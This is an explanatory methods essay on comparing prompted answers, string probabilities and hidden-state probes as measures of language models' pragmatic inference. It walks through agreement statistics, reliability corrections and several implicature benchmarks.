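A probe applied before a model reasons can predict its final answer when reasoning doesn't change that answer much. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five instruction-tuned models just before they began to reason. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC of at least 0.988 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, but between 0.688 and 0.878 for logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Nearly all of Qwen3-8B's final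 answers for "some" are literal, so a probe trained to predict them would have almost no pragmatic examples to learn from. It could reach 99% accuracy by always predicting "literal", even if the hidden states contained a clear pragmatic reading.

Probing along the trace could show when the reading changes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) probed the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. The probes could predict the final answer almost from the start on easy factual questions, but improved gradually on graduate-level science questions. Probes on single tokens performed near chance, so they used probes that combine information from many tokens.

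But a probe in the middle of a trace may detect the words the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles in which a model considers several candidate answers. Just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time, while another identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. In Qwen3-8B, however, a probe that could use the whole trace so far predicted the final answer to general-knowledge questions better than it predicted the next candidate. A probe that finds "not all" early in a trace about Guy's teenage critics may therefore have detected either an interpretation or only the next two words the model will write.

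## How to compare the measurements item by item

If a prompt and a string probability each get 60 of 100 items right, they may succeed on the same 60 items or have as few as 20 in common. The average scores are the same in both cases, so a researcher has to compare the two measurements on each item to learn whether they respond to the same thing.

### Setting up the comparison

Both measurements should use the same items and test the same distinction. If a prompt contrasts "good but not excellent" with "good and possibly excellent", the string comparison should use two continuations that differ in the same way. It should not use "The movie is excellent" to represent the literal reading.

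Both measurements also have to use the same model version and the same context. If one is a chat model's answer and the other is its base model's string probability, they differ in training as well as method. If the chat model answers after a thousand tokens of reasoning, its context also differs from that of a sentence scored immediately after Mary's remark.

Each measurement then gives every item a signed score, positive for the pragmatic reading and negative for the literal one. For a forced choice, this can be the log-odds of the pragmatic option, averaged over both orders of the options. For string probability, it can be the baseline-corrected difference between the two continuations, and for a probe, w · h + b. The sign shows which reading is preferred, and the size shows how strongly. A score of 2.0 from a prompt isn't equivalent to 2.0 from a string comparison, but such differences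 of scale don't affect correlations.

Researchers should choose the corrections before they see how well the measurements agree. Three baselines and three ways of handling length give nine versions of the string score, and the version that agrees best with the prompted answers will do so partly by chance. If researchers need data to choose the corrections, they can use a separate set of items.

Agreement between measurements, accuracy, and fit to human rates are three separate results. Accuracy can only be measured on items with a right answer, and Mary's remark alone doesn't provide one. Two scores that fit human rates equally well may still disagree with each other. If each correlates at 0.6 with human rates, their correlation with each other can be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

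### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a test has 100 items with ten word pairs and ten sentences for each pair. The context makes one reading clearly right, for example by establishing that Mary has seen only ten minutes of the movie. These are the invented results:

| | String probability right | String probability wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt right | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Prompt wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
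| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The measurements agree on 60 items, counting the 10 that both get wrong. But two unrelated measurements with these accuracies would both be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of items and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, so they would agree 56% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they fill:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.09.

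*Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced this use of kappa to check whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when two classifiers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of responses one would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it answered independently the rest of the time.

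When the accuracies differ, kappa can't reach 1. In the invented example, agreement is highest if the prompted answers are correct on all 60 items that the string measurement gets right, which gives 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.55. If one measurement is right on every item, kappa is zero whatever the other's accuracy. In several of Cho's forced-choice conditions, Qwen2 gave the pragmatic verdict on nearly every item, so its kappa with any other measurement would be close to zero.

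Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. For the 100 invented items, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the interval can still be 0.2 wide with 400 items.

**The paired test.** Whether one measurement is more accurate is a different question, and only the 40 items on which they differ help to answer it. The prompt is right on 30 of these and string probability on 10. If the two were equally accurate, each of the 40 would be like a coin toss. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

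χ² = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

The p-value is about 0.002, so the prompt's advantage is unlikely to be luck if the items are independent. String probability still gets 10 items right that the prompt gets wrong, so an ideal combination of the two would score 90%.

Real data can show the same combination of low item-by-item agreement and a clear difference in overall rates. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic classifiers that judged whether models' written reasoning was faithful. On one group of 650 items, the classifiers agreed 50.9% of the time (kappa = 0.11), and they also differed in how often they judged the reasoning faithful (McNemar's test, p < 0.001).

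Researchers who test many models or prompts this way need to correct for the number of tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time.

### Why noise lowers a correlation

Two measurements of the same thing can correlate weakly just because both are noisy. Suppose each item's score is the sum of a stable part and noise that changes with the wording. The reliability of the score, ρ, is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. If the noise in one score is unrelated to the other score, it adds to the spread of the scores without adding to what they have in common. The observed correlation is then

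r(observed) = r(true) × √(ρ₁ρ₂).

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, two measurements would have a correlation of only √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.55 even if the quantities they measure were perfectly correlated. An observed correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an underlying correlation of 0.20 / √0.30 ≈ 0.37.

These reliabilities are realistic for a single prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, gave 15 open models the same science questions in 32 prompt formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and whether the prompt contained worked examples. They measured how consistently the same questions were hard for a model across formats. The reliability of a single format was at most 0.65 in every model. On three other benchmarks, averaging over all 32 formats raised the reliability to at least 0.91, except in models whose single-format reliability was below 0.2.

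To estimate reliability, a researcher can ask about each item in several wordings. Suppose there are four, and the average score from two of them has a correlation of 0.67 across items with the average from the other two. That is the reliability of a two-wording average. The Spearman–Brown formula converts between numbers of wordings:

ρ(K) = Kρ(1) / [1 + (K − 1)ρ(1)],

where K is the number of wordings in the average. Here it gives 0.5 for one wording and 0.8 for all four. Using all four would raise the ceiling on the correlation with string probability from 0.55 to 0.69. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to a different question and points out that the correction is exact for ordinary correlations but only approximate for rank correlations.

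Measuring string probability also requires several wordings, because scoring the same text twice gives the same number. The researcher can paraphrase both continuations, for example by changing "The movie is not excellent" to "The film isn't excellent" and changing the other continuation to match. Cho used three prompts on every item, so correlations between results from the prompts could show how much of the weak relationship between those results and string probability is due to noise.

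The correction can also fail because it assumes the noise in the two scores is unrelated. An awkward candidate sentence might lower both scores and make them seem to agree. The correction also becomes erratic when a reliability is close to zero. When Li and Ni applied it to two measures of how hard training images were for a classifier, it returned impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, for 70 of 100 classes. They recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals to avoid overcorrecting.

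Averaging results across prompts can hide real differences between them. Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B beat Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points without worked examples but lost by 16.6 points with two. Qwen2 would have the higher average, which would hide the reversal. For the same reason, yes/no questions and forced choices should have separate results, as should answers with and without reasoning.

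### Items from the same word pair

The paired test treated the 100 invented items as independent, but they come from only ten word pairs. Suppose the prompt alone is right on every sentence for three pairs, string probability alone is right on every sentence for one, and the two measurements agree on the other six. The counts are still 30 and 10. But if sentences with the same word pair always give the same result, the evidence amounts to three pairs against one, and four fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly 63% of the time.

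The same problem affects Cho's 6,000 items, which use 60 word pairs with 100 sentences each. Scores for different sentences with "good" are likely to be similar. If scores for two sentences from the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the overall average is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times what it would be for independent items, so the 6,000 sentences provide about as much information as 290 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect on a reading test with several questions about each passage. The standard error of a model's score was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for the grouping by passage.

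**Resampling by word pair** is the simplest solution. With Cho's data, a researcher would draw 60 word pairs at random, allowing repeats, and include all 100 of a pair's sentences each time it is drawn. They would then recalculate the statistic and repeat the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. This works for kappa, correlations and differences in accuracy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the method for paraphrases, resampling whole questions because different wordings of one question aren't independent.

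**Mixed-effects models** include the grouping in a regression. Adapted from the version Mandujano Reyes uses to compare language models, the equation for the score of measurement m on sentence i from word pair c is

s = μ + αₘ + u꜀ + δᵢ꜀ + ε.

Here μ is the overall average and αₘ is how far measurement m lies above or below it. The term u꜀ allows some word pairs to be easier than others, δᵢ꜀ does the same for individual sentences, and ε is the remaining noise. A logistic version is better suited to right-or-wrong results. Pasternak used one to compare prompting with string probability, and included terms for the item and the way of marking stress.

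Leaving out the sentence term loses the precision gained by using the same items. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. The standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157 with only the subject term and 0.0130 after adding the question term.

To compare measurements of implicature, the equation above needs another term, v꜀ₘ, which lets the difference between measurements vary by word pair. For example, prompts might do much better than string probability on "some" and worse on "tired". Without v꜀ₘ, the equation assumes that a word pair raises or lowers every measurement by the same amount, so its effect cancels out of the difference. The analysis can then greatly understate the uncertainty about whether the result would hold for new word pairs.

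Grouping also affects what a correlation means. A correlation across all 6,000 sentences combines agreement about which word pairs invite the inference with agreement about which sentences do so within a pair. Scalar diversity concerns the differences between word pairs. To measure agreement about those differences, a researcher can average the 100 scores for each pair, then correlate the 60 averages between methods and with the human rates.

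### The near-twin test

Even strong agreement wouldn't show that a model's answers draw on its own string probabilities. In a grammar test, both might be right because both reflect English grammar. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested whether a model's answers predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model.

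The researchers tested 21 open models from four families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. The first experiment used 1,048 minimal pairs for grammar. The string score was the difference in log probability between the two sentences in a pair. The prompted score used eight prompts. Five asked the model to choose between the sentences, and three asked about each sentence separately.

Both methods were accurate, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.25 between them. Percent agreement alone would have made this weak agreement hard to see. If two methods are each right 85% of the time, a kappa of 0.25 means they agree on 81% of items, when chance alone would give about 75%.

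Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate with string probability, while those with 70 billion or more were more accurate with prompts. This interaction between size and method was significant (a coefficient of 0.22 on the logarithm of size, p < 0.0001). String accuracy hardly changed with size, so the reversal happened because prompted answers improved as models got larger.

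For the main test, Song and colleagues kept 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, since items that every model gets right provide little information. They correlated each model's prompted scores with its own string scores and with those of every other model. More similar models predict each other better, and each model is most similar to itself. The researchers therefore used a regression to control for how similar two models' string scores were, and checked whether a model's own string scores still predicted its prompted scores better than other models' string scores did.

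After this control, models' prompted scores correlated less with their own string scores than with those of unrelated models or more distant members of the same family, by about 0.05. The most similar models compared were OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which exist in several versions trained on the same data in different orders. Their prompted scores had an average correlation of 0.134 with their own string scores and 0.145 with those of the other OLMo models, but the difference was not significant.

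The second experiment used word prediction, with 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, meaningless sentences and random sequences of words. The last two sets have no right answers, so models can't agree simply by all being correct. Here too, the OLMo models' answers had no significant advantage in predicting their own probabilities, with differences between 0.003 and 0.008.

Song and colleagues conclude that the knowledge behind prompted answers is real but distinct from the knowledge models use to assign probabilities to text. Their evidence covers only grammar and word prediction, so it does not show whether the same is true of implicature.

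Pasternak points out that the conclusion rests on null results, and Song and colleagues accept that other settings, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive result. The test also has limited power when twins are very similar. Suppose a model's answers depend on grammar only through its own string scores and correlate with them at 0.15, while those scores correlate with its twin's at 0.95. The answers should then correlate with the twin's scores at 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14. Even in this ideal case, the correlation with the model's own scores would be higher by less than 0.01, about the size of the differences found for OLMo. The meaningless texts may be a fairer test if twins differ more on them.

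Noise makes the advantage even harder to detect. Song and colleagues averaged the correlations from their eight prompts. Averaging each item's eight scores first would have given a more reliable score and probably higher correlations with both the model and its twins.

Studies of other tasks report an advantage for the same model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations by models from other families that had given the same answers. But models from other families aren't nearly identical to it, so similarity could explain this result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers the middle position that models predict themselves better because they can access their own learned concepts, but that this doesn't require explicit awareness of how they process text.

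For implicature, a researcher could collect one OLMo model's prompted answers about Mary's remark and check whether they predict that model's string scores better than they predict its twins' scores. The researcher would need several prompt wordings and many word pairs to detect an advantage as small as the one expected here.

### Adding a probe

A researcher can include a probe in the comparison if it scores every item without having been trained on that item or its word pair. With 60 word pairs, the researcher can train the probe on 54, score the other six, and do this ten times so that each pair is held out once. The ten probes may use different scales, so the researcher needs to standardise their scores before combining them. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, since Yao and colleagues' probes for rhetorical questions had similar overall scores but ranked the same questions quite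 differently.

The probe's training labels must not build in the result. If the researcher uses the model's own prompted answers as labels, the probe is trained to agree with the prompt. If the labels come from human rates, the probe has an advantage in matching people, because the prompted answers and string probabilities are not fitted to that human data. Labels based on what Mary has seen of the movie avoid both problems, provided the usual probe controls rule out cues in the wording.

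Even then, a probe trained on hundreds of labelled items has an advantage over an untrained prompt, partly because the training items are used to choose a good threshold. The researcher can make the comparison fairer by using the same items to set thresholds for the prompt and for string probability.

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with models' output probabilities on whether factual statements were true. The probes were often more accurate, but in many cases this was because they were better calibrated on uncertain items rather than because they gave more correct answers with high confidence. In some cases the two methods did better on different items, and combining them improved accuracy.

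Agreement between a probe and a prompt can also be misleading, because both may depend on the same words in the input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined a study in which models learned from examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. The labels described how a model resolved a conflict between a fact it had learned and a false claim in the prompt. In one condition, Gemma-3-27B predicted the right one of three labels 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The model's accuracy therefore didn't require access to its later hidden states.

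A similar check for implicature would test how well a bag-of-words classifier predicts both the probe's scores and the prompted answers. String probability needs checking too. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) argues that a grammar probe is convincing only if differences in string probability can't explain its success. For items like Mary's remark, the equivalent test is whether the probe still predicts the prompted answers when the items have similar string scores.

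## What the gaps do to benchmark conclusions

Cho asks whether language models have pragmatic competence or only look competent under certain test conditions. Most benchmarks can't settle this, because they report prompted answers and nothing else. The conclusion that a score permits depends on what an internal measurement of the same items would show. That measurement is positive if string probabilities or hidden states separate the pragmatic reading from the literal one, and negative if they don't. Combined with a pass or a fail on the prompt, this gives four outcomes:

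| Prompt | Internal measurement | Ability | Use | The test itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Positive | Good evidence that the model draws the inference | The answer may still depend on other information | One surface cue could explain both results |
| Passes | Negative | Plausible, if the researcher has ruled out bias and guessing | The answer may use information that the measurement missed | The prompt may be too easy or the internal measurement too weak |
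| Fails | Positive | The model may have the ability, or only some of the information it requires | The information doesn't control this answer | The prompt may add task demands, or the internal measurement may reflect a cue in the wording |
| Fails | Negative | Evidence that the ability is missing, if both tests work on other models | Nothing found that the answer could use | Both tests may be insensitive |

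The Qwen2 models in Cho's study passed the forced-choice prompts but did very badly on string probability. A fixed order of options could explain why they passed, and the extra "not" could explain their low string-probability scores, so the two results together are weak evidence about the models' pragmatic ability.

When a model assigns a higher probability to one string than another, that preference can affect what it writes. But a positive probe result doesn't establish whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Waldis and colleagues added interventions for this reason, as did Kwon.

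*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) reports that a probe on Qwen3.8 27B chose among three levels of emphasis with 66.7% accuracy, while the prompted model reached only 55.9% with 500 examples. The study concerns which words a speaker stresses rather than what the speaker implies. The probe was trained on labelled words, which may account for some of its advantage.

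A probe can also succeed by using information that is already in the model's written answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a classifier using only ten features of the visible answer matched or outperformed hidden-state probes. A probe on a finished answer therefore can't show that the model encodes more than it has written unless the probe outperforms such a baseline.

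### Two early benchmarks

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, gave seven models the multiple-choice items that Tsvilodub and colleagues later used to compare scoring methods. Most items had a pragmatic answer, a literal answer and distractors. The researchers took the option number with the highest probability after the question as the model's answer, and tried five random orders of the options.

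Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters performed at about chance, while the largest beat chance on nearly every phenomenon. Size wasn't the only factor, since Flan-T5 XL outperformed a Tk-Instruct model that also has 3 billion parameters but was trained differently.

The small models failed when prompted, and there is no internal measurement to compare with that result. GPT-2, for example, is a base model that wasn't trained to answer numbered questions, so its score doesn't show whether it couldn't make the inference or couldn't handle the question format.

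The larger models' successes also need careful interpretation. When Hu and colleagues removed the story before each remark, accuracy fell most for irony, in people and models alike, so the models were using the context. But when the researchers shuffled the words of the story, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. These models may have relied more on which words the story contained than on what happened in it.

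Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested language models on 600 indirect answers. In one, Esther asks Juan whether he can come to her party, and he says that he has to work. The researchers ended one copy of the exchange with "which means no" and another with "which means yes", and counted the item as correct if the model gave the first a higher probability. This is a prompted judgement, even though it is scored by string probability. The two texts differ only in their last word, and the phrase "which means" calls for an interpretation of Juan's answer.

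Without worked examples, base models scored between 51% and 61%, where guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4 scored 81.8%. People averaged 86.2%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% with five examples that included written reasoning, but text-davinci-001 fell from 74.5% to 67.3% when written reasoning was added.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that pragmatic understanding benefits from a particular kind of tuning, in which each training example has its own instruction. Their best evidence is a comparison between a Cohere base model with 52 billion parameters and the version that Cohere tuned from it:

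| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 60.2% |
| One | 63.0% | 72.8% |
| Five | 65.1% | 75.4% |

Tuning seems to have made almost no difference with no examples, but it made a ten-point difference with five. When the researchers put random labels on the examples, the tuned model did no worse, so the examples must have helped mainly by showing it the format. Tuning may have improved the model's inference or its ability to pick up a format. An internal measurement of both versions could have helped to determine which.

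Newer models still vary widely on both sets of items. In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) reused them in English and adapted them into Chinese. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 97.5% on the multiple-choice items and scored 85.8% on the indirect answers, while Llama 3.2 3B got 57.4% and 62.6%. The eight models tested averaged 70.4% on the indirect answers, below GPT-4's 81.8% in the earlier study. New multiple-choice items from a television comedy were harder than the original ones. Across the eight models, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 41.7% on humour and from 65.7% to 54.4% on irony, though Gemini still outscored a group of ten native speakers.

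On these dialogues, literal interpretations made up a larger share of the models' errors than of people's. That share fell when Cao and colleagues told the models to think about the speaker's mental state and rose when they asked for general step-by-step reasoning. The models' tendency towards literal errors therefore depends partly on the prompt.

### ImplicatureX

The ImplicatureX benchmark by Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tests whether a model drops an implicature once the speaker cancels it. Its 271 items consist of 46 sentences with "some" from telephone conversations, 31 newspaper passages, 144 invented dialogues and 50 dialogues from real telephone conversations. In one invented dialogue, Bo offers to help and Aya says that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo should buy them. Aya then cancels this implicature by adding that Cai must have sorted it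 out by now.

Ninety people used a seven-point scale to rate how likely the implied beliefs were. Each version of an item received five ratings. The researchers converted each rating to its distance from that person's average. They counted an implicature as recognised if its mean converted rating was above zero, and a cancellation as recognised if the cancelling remark lowered that mean.

Models saw the utterance and a proposed interpretation, followed by a question about whether the interpretation was true or false. Recognising the implicature meant giving "True" a higher probability than "False", and recognising the cancellation meant that the probability of "True" fell. The paper uses these numbers to estimate how strongly a model holds a belief. But they are probabilities of answer labels after a question, with all the task demands of any other prompted judgement. The table shows the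 percentage of implicatures recognised, then the percentage of cancellations:

| | "Some" | News | Invented dialogue | Real dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 / 100 | 90 / 90 | 91 / 97 | 78 / 92 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 83 / 93 | 84 / 87 | 81 / 82 | 44 / 36 |
| Qwen 3 32B Thinking | 93 / 98 | 90 / 90 | 77 / 95 | 42 / 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 / 76 | 94 / 68 | 77 / 81 | 60 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 / 87 | 68 / 84 | 23 / 94 | 16 / 66 |
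| Gemma 3 4B | 100 / 57 | 87 / 71 | 71 / 83 | 70 / 72 |

People got both steps right on 72% of the real dialogues, compared with 54% for the best model, Gemma 3 4B, and 34% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models fall short of human understanding, especially in natural conversation.

This comparison is less direct than it looks because the scoring adjusts for bias in people's ratings but not in models' answers. Subtracting each person's average removes any tendency to rate high or low, but a model's tendency to prefer "True" or "False" affects its recognition score, since the right answer in that test is always "True". Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 23% of the implicatures in invented dialogues, well below the 50% expected from guessing, yet its probability for "True" fell after 94% of the cancellations. It may have been sensitive to the implicatures but strongly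 biased against answering "True". Qwen 3 0.6B without thinking scored exactly zero on all four types, presumably because it always preferred "False".

A falling probability isn't conclusive either, since any extra sentence might lower it. The researchers tested irrelevant follow-ups, but they counted a belief as unchanged if the same label stayed ahead, so a model that always prefers "False" would score perfectly.

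In another control, the researchers removed the context and the utterance and asked only whether the belief was true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave the expected answer on every item with "some". This isn't surprising, because a statement such as "some, but not all, places" charge a certain tax is probably true whoever says it. On the invented dialogues, Llama 3.3 70B did better without the conversation (88%) than with it (77%).

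The control also helps explain why some small models beat large ones. Gemma 3 4B recognised 70% of the implicatures in real dialogues, compared with 46% for the 27-billion-parameter version. With the dialogues removed, the smaller model scored 92%, so its lead probably reflects a tendency to answer "True". The result for Qwen 3 4B without thinking is harder to attribute to this tendency, because the model matched people's 78% on real dialogues but scored only 58% without them.

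A fairer score would subtract the log-odds of "True" without the conversation from the log-odds with it, much like baseline correction for string probability.

### Judging and speaking

Most pragmatic benchmarks test how a model interprets what someone else has said. Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, used the same items to test whether models that judge language well also produce it well.

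One task used German questions that assume something false, for example that the AfD, a German party, wants Ukraine to join the EU. As a speaker, the model should reject the assumption. As a judge, it labels a reply as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. Another task tested small words. Jan's mother buys a pear and two bananas, and Jan gets one of the bananas. The model either chooses between "the banana" and "a banana" or judges a finished sentence. The right choice is "a", because "the" would suggest that there was only one. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for judging and then for producing:

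| Model | False assumptions | Small words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 10 | 96 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43 / 21 | 32 / 45 |
| GPT-4o | 63 / 38 | 92 / 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 82 / 100 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 86 / 100 |

The column for false assumptions covers one of two datasets. On the other, GPT-4o was slightly better at producing (84%) than at judging (78%).

False assumptions are easier for the judge because its prompt states the assumption and labels it false, whereas a speaker has to notice the problem unaided and then decide to contradict the question. Even so, Mistral's score of 38% is close to the 33% expected from choosing among three labels at random.

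The models had difficulty with articles because they preferred "a". Many chose it even when "the" was right, although they reliably rejected this error when acting as judges. Producing the right word requires a model to override its usual wording, whereas judging only requires it to notice that the wording is wrong.

Correct judgements often failed to predict correct production on the same item. GPT-4o produced the right article on 64% of the items it had judged correctly and on all of those it had judged wrongly. This odd result may come from mixing items that call for "a" with items that call for "the", because models tended to find "a" easier to produce and "the" easier to judge.

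The format of the replies also affected scores. On a third task, logical deduction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge because only about 5% of its replies were in a usable format. Sieker and Zarrieß warn that their findings may not extend to implicature, but the findings do show that a good score for judging shouldn't replace a test of production.

### Measuring inference through action

Researchers can also have a model act on an instruction instead of asking it what the instruction means. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a speaker might ask a builder for a red stack of three blocks and then for a yellow stack, without giving its height. The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. One speaker, Pia, leaves out only what the builder can correctly infer in this way. The other, Lisa, gives 12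 incomplete instructions, and the inference is wrong for 8 of them. After each attempt, the builder sees the intended structure.

In the first experiment, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 built the structures and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They made the expected inference for 98%, 88.8% and 92.4% of Pia's incomplete instructions, respectively. They were less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions than Pia's, by 0.6 points for GPT, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. On complete instructions, the speaker made no difference.

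In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction instead of giving a rating. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and a question cost 5. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Asking and then building correctly earns 5 points, so asking scores higher on average than guessing when p is below 0.75. For Pia's incomplete instructions p is 1, and for Lisa's it is about 0.33. A builder who has learned this difference should therefore always ask Lisa about incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

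None of the models came close to this. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and built 73.1% of the structures correctly. Gemini asked each speaker about 12 questions and reached 85.6%. Claude asked Pia an average of 8.5 questions and Lisa 9.5, and reached 89.4%. In an earlier experiment with people, those who asked any questions did so on 27.5% of trials with Pia and 37.1% with Lisa, although nobody answered their questions.

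Bila and colleagues conclude that models can detect an unreliable speaker without acting on it. The evidence is good for GPT-5.1, which showed the largest change in confidence but asked Lisa no questions. However, the ratings and the questions came from separate sessions, and asking for a rating after every instruction may have made the speaker's reliability more prominent. A trained habit of asking or not asking questions could also hide what a model has inferred. Unlike a multiple-choice score, the game does show whether a model's inference helps it complete a task.

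### What researchers can't check in closed models

Without a model's weights, outside researchers can't train a probe, steer the model or replace its hidden states, and they often can't obtain token probabilities either. Ruis and colleagues had to score ChatGPT and GPT-4 by their written answers, while the other models only had to give the correct answer, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the wrong one.

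Sampling is a partial substitute for reading a model's probabilities directly. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from the GPT models and used the proportion of "True" answers as the probability. Suppose the real probability is 0.02 before a cancellation and 0.005 after it. Ten samples will usually contain no "True" answers either time, so the item counts as a failure. With an open model, the researchers would have seen the drop. This may be one reason GPT-5.4 Thinking recognised only 36% of the cancellations in real dialogues, compared with 84% for Qwen 3 32B Thinking.

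More samples help, but only up to a point. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 32 samples from each closed model in a game where players guess a number from a clue. The best models were about as accurate as people. Thirty-two samples give a reasonable estimate of the average guess but are too few to measure small changes in the probability of an unlikely answer.

A closed model may not have the same gap as an open one, even if the two score about the same when prompted, because similar scores can have different causes. In the study of emphasis, GPT-4o scored 54.9% when prompted, almost the same as Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen's hidden states contain more than its answers show, but nobody outside OpenAI can probe GPT-4o to find out whether the same is true of it.

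*When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) illustrates the risk, though its task is finding texts with parallel rhetorical structure, not pragmatic inference. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.93 with a probe and 0.18 with a prompt. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus scored 0.90 and 0.91 with prompts. The paper attributes the difference to open models failing to use what they encode. Size seems at least as likely a cause, since this open model has only 1 billion parameters. Either way, Llama's large gap would have been a poor predictor of how well the closed models answered.

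An open-model result is more likely to carry over to a closed model if it holds across several sizes and model families, and if the closed model behaves similarly in tests that don't need internal access, such as reversing the answer options, rewording the question or removing the speaker's remark. Even prompted scores don't always carry over between families. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, the Llama and Gemini models averaged 66.1% in English and 56.3% in Chinese, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models averaged 67.4% in English and 70.7% in Chinese.

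### Which measurement should count

The argument for judging a model by its prompted answer is that users see nothing else. If someone politely refuses an offer and the model takes the reply literally, a probe that could have found the refusal in the hidden states doesn't help that person. Pasternak, who likens prompting to a comprehension test, considers the objection that prompted judgements show only factual knowledge, like knowing a recipe for bread. He replies that the knowledge behind these judgements matters as much for modelling language as the knowledge behind string probability.

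However, users rarely ask a model to choose between numbered interpretations. They ask for advice or give it a task. The studies of speaking and building found that good judgements don't guarantee good replies or actions, so the argument from users' experience supports testing replies and actions directly more than it supports multiple-choice benchmarks.

Internal measurements can distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that has it but fails to express it. The first may need different training, while the second may need only a clearer prompt, as Cohere's tuned model apparently did. But a positive internal result supports the conclusion that a model has the knowledge only after researchers have controlled for surface cues and carried out a successful intervention.

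The right measurement therefore depends on the claim. A company choosing a model for customer service should test the model's replies to customers who hint or refuse indirectly, and doesn't need a probe. A researcher who writes that a model can't draw implicatures needs more evidence than a failed prompt, because that claim is about ability.
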